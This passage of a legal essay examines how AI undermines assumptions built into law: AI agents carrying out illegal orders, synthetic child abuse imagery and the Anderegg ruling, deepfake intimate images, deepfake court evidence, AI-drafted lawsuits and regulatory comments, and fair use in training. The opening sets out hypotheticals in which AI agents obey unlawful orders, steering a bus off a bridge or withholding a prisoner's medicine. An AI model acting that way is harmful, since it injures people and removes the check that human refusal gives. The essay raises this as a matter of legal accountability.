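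O'Keefe and colleagues worry about what happens if AI agents replace those people. They call agents that obey their masters without caring about the law "AI henchmen", and imagine a president who uses a hacking unit of such agents to kill a political opponent by steering his self-driving campaign bus off a bridge. A human officer would have a legal duty to refuse. After the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on presidential immunity, the president might believe she could not be prosecuted. Her subordinates' fear of punishment would then matter even more, but AI agents have no such fear.

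In their other, more ordinary example, a prisoner must take medicine every day for a month or lose his sight. To punish him for a disrespectful remark, the warden forges a doctor's note stopping the medicine, and the prisoner goes partly blind. He can sue the warden under section 1983, the federal statute that lets people sue state officials who violate their rights, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he could not sue it, because section 1983 applies only to a "person". There would also be no official at fault on whose behalf the state could pay. The medical staff would have been deceived, and the state itself is immune in places such as Alabama. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that the prisoner would have no remedy. That may go slightly too far, since an official who installed the agent knowing that it did such things might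 be liable, but proving this would be much harder than proving who forged a note.

The bus and the prison involve different kinds of failure. The prison case is a gap in the law, which a legislature could close with an attribution rule that makes the state responsible for what its agents do. The president's order is just as illegal as before, but she no longer has to find anyone willing to carry it out, and no attribution rule would restore that constraint.

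This check may never have been very effective. Many soldiers and officials have obeyed appalling orders, and an AI agent that reliably refused illegal ones would be an improvement on them. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that in roles such as policing, prisons and the military, governments should use only AI agents that have shown they will obey the law. They consider banning AI from government work, but are sceptical because the public would lose the benefits and governments may need AI to supervise other AI. They also admit that nobody yet knows how to make an AI system reliably follow any set of rules.

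Even if somebody solves that problem, copies of one model will probably all respond to an illegal order the same way. When a thousand officials receive such an order, they decide separately, and a handful of refusals or one leak to a newspaper may be enough to stop it. With AI, the check would depend on how one model had been trained and whether the government giving the orders could have it retrained. Kolt makes a similar point about AI that drafts laws and judgments, since a few underlying models would shape all of them.

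## Which laws presuppose a real recording of a real event?

The laws on child abuse imagery, the laws on intimate images shared without consent, and the rules for admitting recordings in court were all written on the assumption that a realistic image or voice comes from a real person. For most of the twentieth century, a photograph of someone in a room was good evidence that the person had been there, because few people could retouch a negative convincingly. Lawmakers could therefore write rules about recordings without asking separately whether the recorded event had happened. Some rules do not depend on this assumption. The American robocall statute, for instance, covered "artificial" voices long before AI could produce convincing ones.

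### Images of children

American constitutional law treats child abuse imagery as a special case because of how it is made. The First Amendment already did not protect obscenity, but to prove obscenity a prosecutor must persuade a jury that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest, is patently offensive and has no serious value. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban the sale of sexual images of children without meeting that test. The Court reasoned that making the images abuses a child, that they are a permanent record whose circulation prolongs the harm, and that selling them gives people a reason to make more. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it relied on similar reasons to let states punish people for having the material at home.

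These reasons presuppose that there was a child in front of the camera. In 1982 the film itself was usually proof enough of that.

Congress noticed the weakness early, and in 1996 it extended the federal ban on child pornography to any image that "appears to be" of a minor, including computer-generated ones. The Supreme Court struck this provision down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), because it covered speech that "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". The government had also argued that it would struggle to prove any image was real once fakes became good enough. The Court replied that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech. It also doubted that fakes would sustain the trade in real images, since few people would risk prison by abusing children if computer-generated images would suffice. Nobody could test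 this prediction in 2002, because computers could not yet produce adequate substitutes.

Justices Thomas and O'Connor warned that technology might make the older laws unenforceable. Thomas noted that the government could not name a defendant who had been acquitted by claiming that his images were computer-generated. He thought a narrower ban might be justified if that changed.

Whether AI has opened a gap here depends on the purpose of the ban. If the purpose is to protect the children in the pictures, the law has good reason to leave out images with no child in them. But real abuse still becomes harder to prosecute, because a picture no longer proves that there was a victim, and defendants can claim that genuine images are synthetic. In *United States v. Kimler* (2003), a federal appeals court dismissed this worry: "Juries are still capable of distinguishing between real and virtual images."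 That was a claim about the images of 2003, and it may not hold for AI-generated ones.

Congress responded to *Free Speech Coalition* with the PROTECT Act of 2003. One part narrowed the 1996 definition to computer images "indistinguishable from" those of a real minor, and let defendants escape conviction by proving that no real child was used to make the image. Defendants may be unable to prove this, since people who download an image seldom know where it came from. The Court had warned in 2002 that such a defence raises serious constitutional difficulties. Another part, section 1466A of the criminal code, forbids obscene images of minors, whether or not the minor exists. It relies on obscenity law instead of *Ferber*, so it does not presuppose a victim.

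Applying Section 1466A proved difficult in the case of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. According to the Seventh Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), Meta reported an Instagram user in October 2023 for sending a minor images that appeared to be AI-generated. Investigators traced the account to Anderegg. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images made with Stable Diffusion, an image generator he had installed on his laptop, and with sending them to a minor. They conceded that the images showed no actual child.

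The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, upheld the dismissal. The decision rested on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish someone merely for keeping obscene films at home. According to the opinion, reproduced in full in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the government argued that *Stanley* covered only images of adults, but the judges answered that the ruling had depended on where the material was kept, not on its content. The government also argued that fakes help abusers groom children, make abuse seem normal, sustain the market for real images and hide real victims among imaginary ones. The Supreme Court had rejected all of these arguments in 2002 but left room for stronger evidence of a link to abuse.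 The government offered none, and the judges found the published research inconclusive.

The ruling is narrow. Anderegg still faces the other charges, and in *United States v. Eddie Seaton* another appeals court held in 2025 that the First Amendment does not protect receiving obscene anime images of children. Before AI, the right in *Stanley* meant little in practice, because nobody had a right to buy obscene material, import it or send it across state lines. Someone who had it at home had usually broken another law to get it, whereas someone who generates it on a laptop may not have. *Stanley* thus also presupposed that obscene material comes into the house from outside. Prosecutors can still charge production, but the Seventh Circuit did not decide whether that charge can apply to someone who makes such images at home and shows them to nobody.

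Judge John Lee, who wrote the opinion, added a separate one asking the Supreme Court for guidance, and a colleague joined him. He mentioned an argument the government had not made, that AI might increase demand for real abuse images, which was the concern in *Osborne*, because researchers had found hundreds of them in a major dataset for training image generators. The link to demand is weaker than in the older cases, because a company that collects existing images from the web in bulk pays nobody to make new ones.

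Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the Supreme Court's 2002 reasoning needs another look, and Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Court to clarify the law. They may well be right. Lyons also argues that the 2002 Court could not have imagined AI-generated abuse imagery on this scale, but at least two of the justices imagined something very like it and said so.

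Congress could close the gap in wiretap law by adding the words "or other" before "acquisition", but it cannot extend the child pornography exception to the First Amendment by redrafting a statute, because the Supreme Court based that exception on the harm to a real child. Only the Court or a constitutional amendment can extend it. Congress can act more freely where a real child is involved in some other way. For example, a separate provision, which the Court left alone in 2002, covers innocent photographs of real children that someone has altered to look sexual, even though the event shown never happened.

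### Intimate images of real people

The same is true of most sexual deepfakes of adults. New Jersey had one of the first laws against sharing intimate images without consent, in force since 2004. It covered any photograph, film, recording or other reproduction of "the image of another person whose intimate parts are exposed", or who is engaged in a sexual act. Suppose a man photographs a colleague in a raincoat, uses a program to replace the raincoat with a naked body, and posts the result. Her intimate parts were never exposed, and the body in the picture does not belong to any real person. A prosecutor could argue that the picture is still a reproduction of her image, but the rule of lenity would favour the man. New Jersey passed a separate law on deepfakes in April 2025.

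The early drafters thought of the harm as a breach of privacy, in which someone reveals something that really happened. A fake reveals no real event, but the woman it depicts still has to face her colleagues.

Virginia's statute already covered images "created by any means whatsoever" that depict another person. A 2019 amendment made clear that "another person" includes someone whose picture was used to make the image and who is recognisable from it. A prosecutor therefore has to prove whom the image shows, but not that the scene took place.

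Federal law took longer. A 2022 statute lets victims sue people who disclose their intimate images, but the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* describes its application to fakes as unsettled. In April 2025, Congress passed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which makes it a crime to publish intimate images online without consent. The act defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate image of an identifiable person, created or altered by technological means, that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic one.

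The Act has separate offences for genuine images and forgeries. For a genuine image of an adult, the prosecutor must show that the publisher knew, or should have known, that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when the image was made. A forgery records no private moment, so Congress instead requires that the person did not consent to publication. The publisher must also have intended or caused harm, and the image must not be a matter of public concern. The drafters were less careful with the requirement that what the image depicts was not "voluntarily exposed" in public, which they kept for forgeries even though the depicted scene never happened. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor.

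NAAG notes that courts may infer that the 2022 statute's right to sue covers only genuine images, because Congress treated forgeries as separate offences in 2025 and did not amend the older statute. But the new Act defines a forgery as a kind of "intimate visual depiction", a term it takes from the 2022 statute, which suggests that the term already covered forgeries. This seems the better reading, though Congress did not settle the question.

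A crude or prominently labelled fake may fall outside the Act because it is not "indistinguishable" from a real image, even if everyone who knows the victim recognises her. Virginia's wording has no such requirement. The federal offences also cover publishing and threatening to publish the image, but not making it. In 2026 Minnesota passed a law against "nudification" technology, which turns a picture of a clothed person into a nude. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in July. Masnick (2026), who has no sympathy for such tools or for xAI, considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional.

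Prosecutors began using the federal Act fairly quickly. James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty in April 2026 to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene representations of child abuse. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, reports in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* that he harassed at least six women with nude images of them, some real and some AI-generated, and that prosecutors believe he was the first person convicted under the Act. Court Watch's *Fake Images and Real Victims* identifies the forgery charge as the one covering images of adults. A judge later sentenced him to 15 years, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The forgery charge carries at most two years, so nearly all of that sentence must be for the other crimes.

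Two complaints that Brooklyn prosecutors unsealed in May 2026 may be a better test of the Act by itself. In *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York alleges that Cornelius Shannon published at least 360 albums of deepfakes depicting about 90 women, and that Arturo Hernandez published about 113 albums depicting about 50. The women included celebrities, politicians and private individuals. Neither case would have been simple under a statute like New Jersey's, because prosecutors do not allege that any of the scenes took place.

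The Act also requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Covering only identical copies limits the protection, because a generator can produce a slightly different fake in seconds. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing these requirements in May 2026 and opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026). It has since warned 12 companies that offer nudification tools, in writing, that they appear to have no process for removal requests. According to the FTC, they could be fined up to $53,088 per violation.

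### Recordings in court

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party offering a recording to produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that it is what the party claims. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the recording genuine. Testimony from someone who was there, or who recognises the voice, is usually enough. The threshold is low because the jury will decide whether the recording is genuine after hearing both sides, and because most exhibits are undisputed. If every photograph needed an expert, many people could not afford to bring a small case.

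Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) gives the abstract of an article arguing that this arrangement rests on an "unstated premise" that the people who judge authenticity can tell genuine media from synthetic well enough for the process to work, or at least know when they cannot. This is already doubtful for voices. In an experiment that Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid published in 2025, listeners took an AI clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. A woman identifying her husband's voice would presumably do better, but Rule 901 also accepts a witness who has heard the voice only once.

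The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considered a possible Rule 901(c) on fabricated electronic evidence in November 2024, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. The rule concerns recordings that may be fake, whereas proposed Rule 707 concerns a machine's conclusions. According to the committee's agenda for May 2026, the party challenging an item would first have to provide evidence from which a jury could find that it was a deepfake. The party offering it would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. The judge would decide this second question, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

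Suppose a woman offers a recording of her former husband threatening her by phone. Under Rule 901, she can testify that she knows his voice, and the jury will hear the recording. Under the draft rule, he could respond with phone records that show no call, or with an analyst's report that the file contains signs of editing. She would then have to persuade the judge that the recording is authentic, perhaps with the original file and the phone that recorded it.

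The draft would probably help in a case like this, because it makes somebody look into where the recording came from. It would not make anyone better at spotting fakes, and there is no reason to think judges can detect them by ear when jurors cannot. It would also cost money. A man who knows he never made the call may have no evidence except his own denial, and it is not clear that a denial would trigger the second step.

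*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material convincing enough to produce an indictment. The government later asked the court to dismiss the case, but the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI was involved. Neither Rule 901 nor the draft would have prevented the indictment, because the rules of evidence, except those on privilege, do not apply to grand juries.

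By May 2026 the committee had worked on deepfakes at six meetings and prepared the draft, but had not approved it. One reason for its caution is the shortage of cases. In U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026), a witness cites a November 2025 search by the committee's reporter, the scholar who prepares its drafts, that found no reported case discussing a deepfake offered in evidence. This is limited reassurance, because trial rulings often go unreported and a successful fake leaves no ruling to find. In September 2025 a California trial judge threw out a civil suit, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness. The fake was clumsy, which is partly why we know about it. Brinsa reports that the committee learned of the Texas fabrication only because a judge mentioned it in answer to a survey. Even so, by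 early November 2026 officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole project on AI evidence, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

Conversely, people can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, which lawyers call the "deepfake defence" and which is also known as the "liar's dividend". *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises new guidance that Canadian judges should neither accept such a claim just because the technology exists nor brush it aside. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that police body camera footage had been manipulated. Under the first step of the American draft, a party similarly could not demand proof merely by claiming that a recording is a deepfake.

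Some evidence on how well the tactic works comes from politics. In five survey experiments by Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real political scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians. When the report was in writing, falsely calling it misinformation won back more support than apologising or keeping quiet, but it did little against video. Jurors may respond differently from survey respondents, and the tactic may work better now that convincing fake video is much more common. A defendant also needs to persuade fewer people than a politician does, because one doubtful juror can be enough to prevent a conviction.

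Intimate-image law has adapted best of the three areas, though problems remain. Legislators replaced the assumption that the image is a real recording with a different fact, that it shows an identifiable person who did not agree to its publication. A prosecutor can prove this without knowing how the image was made. The same approach does not work for synthetic images of children who do not exist, because there is nobody to identify, or for evidence, because a court needs to know whether the event happened. The evidence rules are easier to change, and in the meantime a judge who suspects a fake can exclude a recording under general rules or let the other side call an expert. A prosecutor who has to prove that a child in abuse imagery is real has no comparable options.

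## Which laws relied on production being slow or costly?

Copying a book, drafting a lawsuit and writing to a regulator all used to take money or hours of work. Few laws limit how much of this people may do, because the expense and effort already kept the amount down. This constraint on copying disappeared in the 1990s, and generative AI is now removing it for writing.

### Costs that nobody designed

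Surden's *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007) builds on Lawrence Lessig's point that law, prices, social norms and physical or technical barriers all restrain behaviour by making it harder, riskier or more expensive. Surden calls the barriers structural constraints. They can be explicit, like a fence put up to keep people out, or latent, like the difficulty of finding fish before cheap sonar, which nobody designed. One of Surden's own examples was sequencing a stranger's DNA without permission to learn which diseases they might get, which in 2007 was so expensive that society could do without a law against it.

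People can break a law and risk punishment afterwards, whereas enough expense or difficulty stops nearly everyone beforehand, without police or courts. But that barrier can disappear without a vote or a debate, which Surden compares to repealing a law without any legislature deciding to. Most of his essay concerns the difficulty of watching people and finding things out about them, but he says copyright law also assumed this kind of barrier.

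Surden borrows from the economist Gary Becker the idea that people break a law when they expect to gain more than they expect to lose, and that the expected loss is the chance of conviction multiplied by the penalty. If we add what the act itself costs, a person does something when

b > c + p × F

where b is the benefit to that person, c is the private cost of doing it, p is the chance of conviction and F is the penalty. If c is higher than almost anyone's b, lawmakers can leave F at zero.

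Suppose a town council must send a reasoned reply to every written objection to a planning application. The town has 10,000 residents, who value objecting at anywhere from £0 to £50, spread evenly. Writing an objection takes an evening, which each resident values at £49, so only the 200 who value objecting at more than that will write. If a chatbot cuts the cost of writing to £1, 9,800 will write. At £10 per reply, the council's bill rises from £2,000 to £98,000, although the rule is the same and residents care no more about the building than before.

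The council would have had little warning. If the cost had earlier fallen from £200 to £50, objections would have stayed at zero, and the surge would have come only with the last part of the fall. The council could cut objections back to 200 by making people expect to lose £48 in fines, but fining people for objecting would be absurd.

### Copying for nothing

Until 1997, American law made copyright infringement a crime only if the infringer acted "for purposes of commercial advantage or private financial gain." This was a reasonable test for serious cases when copying cost money. Anyone who pressed ten thousand bootleg records had to pay for vinyl and machinery, and hardly anyone would do that except to sell them.

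In the winter of 1993–94 David LaMacchia, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran a bulletin board on the university's network where users uploaded commercial software, including Excel and SimCity 2000, for others to download free. Prosecutors estimated the losses at more than a million dollars. Because LaMacchia took no payment, they could not use the criminal copyright statute and instead charged him with conspiring to commit wire fraud. In *United States v. LaMacchia* (1994), Judge Richard Stearns dismissed the case because he thought the government was using the fraud statute to get around the limits Congress had set on copyright crimes. He called LaMacchia's conduct "heedlessly irresponsible" at best, but left it to Congress to make it criminal.

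Congress had made profit an element of the crime and had not considered that somebody might give away a million dollars' worth of other people's software. While copying was expensive, money was practically the only benefit large enough to outweigh the cost. Once copying cost next to nothing, a mild wish to be generous or admired was enough, and this left a gap in the criminal law. The software companies could still have sued LaMacchia for damages, but a student could not have paid them a million dollars.

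Congress responded with the No Electronic Theft Act of 1997. The Act widened "financial gain" to include receiving other copyrighted works, so it covers people who swap copies. It also created an offence with no profit requirement, for anyone who wilfully copies or distributes works with a total retail value of more than $1,000 within 180 days. This offence depends directly on the scale of copying, for which the profit requirement had been an indirect test.

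### Suing without a lawyer

Americans have had a statutory right to represent themselves in federal court since 1789. Filing a civil case costs $405, and courts waive the fee for people who cannot pay. The larger obstacle was writing the complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. It has to explain why a federal court may hear the case and state enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss, which is hard to do without legal training.

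*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines more than 4.5 million federal civil cases since 2005, excluding those brought by prisoners, for effects of AI. The share of self-represented cases stayed at about 11% until 2022, then rose to 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8% in 2025. The number of these cases rose from an earlier average of 23,210 a year to 41,490 in 2025. The number of plaintiffs without lawyers roughly doubled, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly.

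Shah and Levy expected easier drafting to matter most where drafting is most of the work, so they grouped case types by how often people had gone without a lawyer before AI. The self-represented share rose sharply in types where this was already common, such as civil rights and foreclosure, but barely moved in others, such as patents and product liability.

Courts record each event in a case, such as a motion or an order, as a docket entry. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI, partly because there were more cases and partly because the average number of entries per case had risen from 16.9 to 23.3. The cases did not take longer to finish.

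This evidence is indirect, so Shah and Levy tested the complaints themselves. They ran 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-generated text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample includes lawyers' complaints, and the archive it came from contains relatively few by self-represented people, so 18% is not the share of self-represented plaintiffs who use AI. Shah and Levy suspect that share is higher.

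*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* does not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise in people going to court without lawyers. Everyone got access to chatbots at the same time, so there is no comparison group without them, and the argument relies on how flat the rate had been for two decades. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. Household debt has grown, and people who fall behind get sued and can't afford lawyers. In 2025 the federal government also gave up many of the cases it used to bring on the public's behalf, leaving people to sue for themselves.

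The debt argument doesn't fit the figures well, because people sued by their creditors are defendants, and the number of defendants without lawyers fell. The retreat from enforcement may explain some of the jump in 2025, but not the rise to 14.5% the year before. Georgetown Law's doubts about AI detectors are more persuasive, because detectors have wrongly flagged a lot of writing by non-native English speakers. One false alarm in 800 is reassuring for lawyers' prose, which presumably made up most of the sample, but much less so for a complaint that an immigrant wrote alone.

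*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found much the same rise without using a commercial detector. It covers about 2.8 million federal filings and counts only plaintiffs. The self-represented share of plaintiffs grew by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before ChatGPT and by about three points a year afterwards, reaching 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. Over the same period, the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, which is evidence against poverty as the main cause.

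Cohen-Sasson then flagged complaints as probably AI-assisted if they had unusually even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and many words that chatbots favour. Among complaints that did not use a standard court form, the flagged ones cited more law, with a median of about 6.0 citations per thousand words against 4.4 for the rest. But of the cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. Victories were too rare in both groups to compare. The flagged complaints also came more often from people with no earlier case in the sample, so a few repeat litigants do not account for them.

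Federal courts hear only a small part of American litigation. State courts are easier to get into, so the effect of AI may be larger in them. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026), Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in more than a third of 2026 civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases.

### Whom the old cost kept out

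Not all of these new lawsuits are a problem. The expense and effort of drafting kept out people who could not pay a lawyer or spend weeks learning procedure, however good their claims were. A cleaner with a sound claim for unpaid wages might not sue, while a rich man with a grudge could. Surden argues that latent constraints in general block harmless and useful conduct along with the unwanted kind. When such a constraint disappears, he advises lawmakers to forbid only the conduct they object to rather than restore the constraint.

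The figures on outcomes give this some support. If the old cost had mainly kept out hopeless cases, the new plaintiffs should be failing much more often than earlier ones. Shah and Levy found that among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, dismissals went from about 60% to 63% and settlements from about 20% to 23%. The number of settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of these people may have settled for very little, but several hundred more each quarter presumably got something. Cohen-Sasson found a higher dismissal rate for flagged complaints, which is a reason for caution, though a dismissed plaintiff has at least had a hearing of some kind.

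Defendants could gain even more. Companies that buy unpaid debts file lawsuits in bulk, so they could draft them cheaply long before AI, but the people they sued had no cheap way to draft a response. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan report in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (2026) that more than 70% of defendants in debt cases lose because they never respond. New York has a form with boxes for defendants to tick their defences, but one is for "laches", which means that the other side waited unreasonably long to sue. A chatbot can explain the term, although rules against practising law without a licence may discourage companies from offering one for this purpose.

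The burden falls on the courts. A federal court cannot simply stop accepting lawsuits the way the science-fiction monthly *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions in February 2023, after AI helped raise their number fivefold. Nor can it add judgeships, which only Congress can create. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare* describes a man named Sauve who used ChatGPT and Claude to file a complaint with 50 additional documents. Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed it in a 14-page ruling and ordered court staff to shred anything further from him. Schiltz regards the trend of AI-assisted filings as "an existential threat to the federal courts". His order restored a limit on filing, but only for Sauve. A fine would probably not have stopped Sauve, since he was living in his car.

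Curl and colleagues raise a different objection, that cheaper legal work need not make justice cheaper. Winning a lawsuit depends on doing better than the other side, so if both sides can write motions at a tenth of the cost, both may write ten times as many. They point to discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. Searchable files should have made it cheaper, but there were soon far more files to search, and lawyers learned to ask for too much or to overwhelm their opponents with documents. Among America's largest companies, average litigation costs in big cases nearly doubled between 2000 and 2008. Curl and colleagues admit that this evidence is thin and does not show what digitization caused.

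Shah and Levy's data contain an early sign of such an arms race. Cases in which both sides had lawyers also produced more docket entries in the first 180 days, up from 18.2 to 22.5. An arms race would offset part of the gain, because a plaintiff who can now write a complaint for free may also have to answer twenty motions. Levy told 404 Media that the door to the courts opens wider but the queue may get longer. So far the data show wider access but no longer wait, since cases still finish as quickly as before.

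### Comments on regulations

American federal agencies must publish most proposed rules for public comment and respond to significant comments before they issue the final rule. A court can strike the rule down if the agency ignores a serious objection. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets no limit on how many comments people may send. The duty to respond presupposes that serious objections are scarce, because each one takes knowledge and a few hours to write.

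A large number of comments is not in itself a legal problem. *How Many Comments is a Lot* (Marcum and Paine, 2026), written by two former officials who had to read such comments, points out that few proposals draw more than 100,000 and that the Act does not require agencies to consider the number. An agency can answer fifty thousand copies of one letter with one paragraph if it can tell they are copies. That is getting harder. According to *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that work with public comments, campaigns increasingly reword each copy, sometimes with a language model, which defeats a standard method of finding duplicates.

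Large numbers of comments still seem to influence regulators. In June 2025 southern California's air quality regulator considered phasing out gas-powered appliances and received more than 20,000 comments opposing the idea. Its board then rejected the proposal by 7 votes to 5, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reprinted by Government Technology, found that the comments had come through CiviClick, which sells an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". A public affairs consultant took credit for the campaign.

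The regulator's staff wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three said they knew nothing about the comments. CiviClick denies sending anything without consent or using AI to fabricate messages. Five replies are too few to show how many of the 20,000 comments were false, and nobody has established how much of the text AI wrote. CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) covers the request for an official inquiry. If the comments changed any votes, they did so by looking like public opinion. People could mistake them for it only because sending an email to a regulator used to mean that somebody cared.

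People can fake public opinion without AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of federal net neutrality rules were fake, and that one college student had sent 7.7 million of them. Until September 2026, people could also inflate the official count on the government's website without writing anything. The form asked how many people a comment represented and accepted any number up to 999,999, as Marcum and Haddad (2026) explain in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*. When they tried it, the count on one proposal rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

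AI could add a large supply of different, competent arguments. An industry that wanted to delay a rule could ask a model for three thousand separate objections, each citing a real study, and the agency would have to work through them all or risk losing in court over one it missed. This would strain the duty to respond much more than 20,000 versions of one complaint. Still, an objection that exposes a real flaw in a rule is worth having, whoever or whatever thought of it. Agencies can also use AI to sort what they receive. In April 2026, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, began looking for someone to study comment processing, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026).

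### Learning from books at scale

Copyright law restricts copying a book but has never restricted learning from it. A novelist may read a hundred thrillers, learn how they work and write a rival one without owing anyone anything. AI companies copy whole books so that their models can learn from them, and they defend this as fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about whether a model that learns from books is like a person who reads them.

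In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use. The plaintiffs had complained that the model would produce a mass of competing works. Alsup replied that they might as well complain about "training schoolchildren to write well", since copyright does not protect authors from competition. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria called the comparison inapt because a schoolchild who learns from books may later write a few, while one person using a language model can produce countless competing works in a fraction of the time. He thought this flooding of the market could weigh heavily against fair use.

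The judges were in effect arguing about a factual presupposition. The freedom to learn from books did authors little harm when the learners were people who needed months or years to write a book. The usual test is to change only the speed of writing. If the purpose of copyright is to stop people from taking an author's expression, nothing has gone wrong, because copyright is meant to allow a new thriller that copies no sentences. If the purpose is to keep writing worthwhile, and thousands of machine-made thrillers leave a novelist unable to sell hers, the freedom to learn now undermines that purpose. The statute gives Chhabria some support, since it requires judges to consider the effect "upon the potential market" for the work. But courts had usually understood this to mean sales lost to copies or close substitutes, not to any new book in the same genre.

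The outcomes were the opposite of what the judges' reasoning suggested. Chhabria ruled for Meta on training because the thirteen authors had offered no meaningful evidence that AI books had hurt their sales. Alsup ruled against Anthropic for building a library from millions of pirated books, a separate issue that is much easier to prove than a flooded market. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

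In November 2025, two European courts ruled on the narrower question of whether a trained model contains copies of the works it learned from. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it does not store the pictures it was trained on. A week later, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this counted as reproduction. The Munich ruling also weakens the comparison between a model and a human reader, because a person who memorises a song has not legally made a copy of it.

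Chhabria's theory still needs evidence, and the harm will probably be uneven. He suggested that people would keep buying Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson, but that lesser-known books about Johnson might lose readers to AI-generated ones. Authors with the smallest sales would therefore have the best claims under his theory, but they can least afford the economists they would need to prove them.

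## Which rules relied on watching being expensive?

Watching people used to take a lot of work. An investigator had to follow someone for a month to learn where they went that month, and had to visit the offices that held their records to learn about their past. Both were usually legal, and lawmakers could leave them that way because few people were worth the effort.

### Practical obscurity

A CBS news correspondent asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family, whose company, according to the Pennsylvania Crime Commission, was dominated by organised crime. The FBI released the records of three of them after they had died, but refused to release any record of Charles Medico. American law lets anyone request federal documents, but exempts law enforcement records whose release would invade someone's privacy without justification. The journalists argued that releasing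 Medico's record would barely invade his privacy, since arrests and convictions are public events.

In *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against journalists who had requested the FBI's summary of Charles Medico's criminal record. The Court saw "a vast difference" between a single computerised summary and the same facts scattered across courthouse files, county archives and police stations around the country. It adopted the government's phrase "practical obscurity" for what Medico stood to lose, meaning that the information was not secret but was laborious to find or combine. The Court added that a computer keeps facts that people would otherwise have forgotten long before the subject turned 80, when the FBI discarded its files.

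The ruling protected Medico from journalists, neighbours and employers, but not from the FBI, which held such files on more than 24 million people and kept using them. Whether the government may assemble a picture of someone's life for its own use is mostly a Fourth Amendment question.

### Four weeks behind a car

In 1983 the Supreme Court held that police could use a radio beeper to help them follow a car on public roads, because anyone could have watched it go by. Federal agents later attached a GPS device to Antoine Jones's car and tracked it for 28 days. In 2012 the Court held that this was a search, but the majority's reason was that the agents had physically attached the device to the car, much as Olmstead had made physical entry the test.

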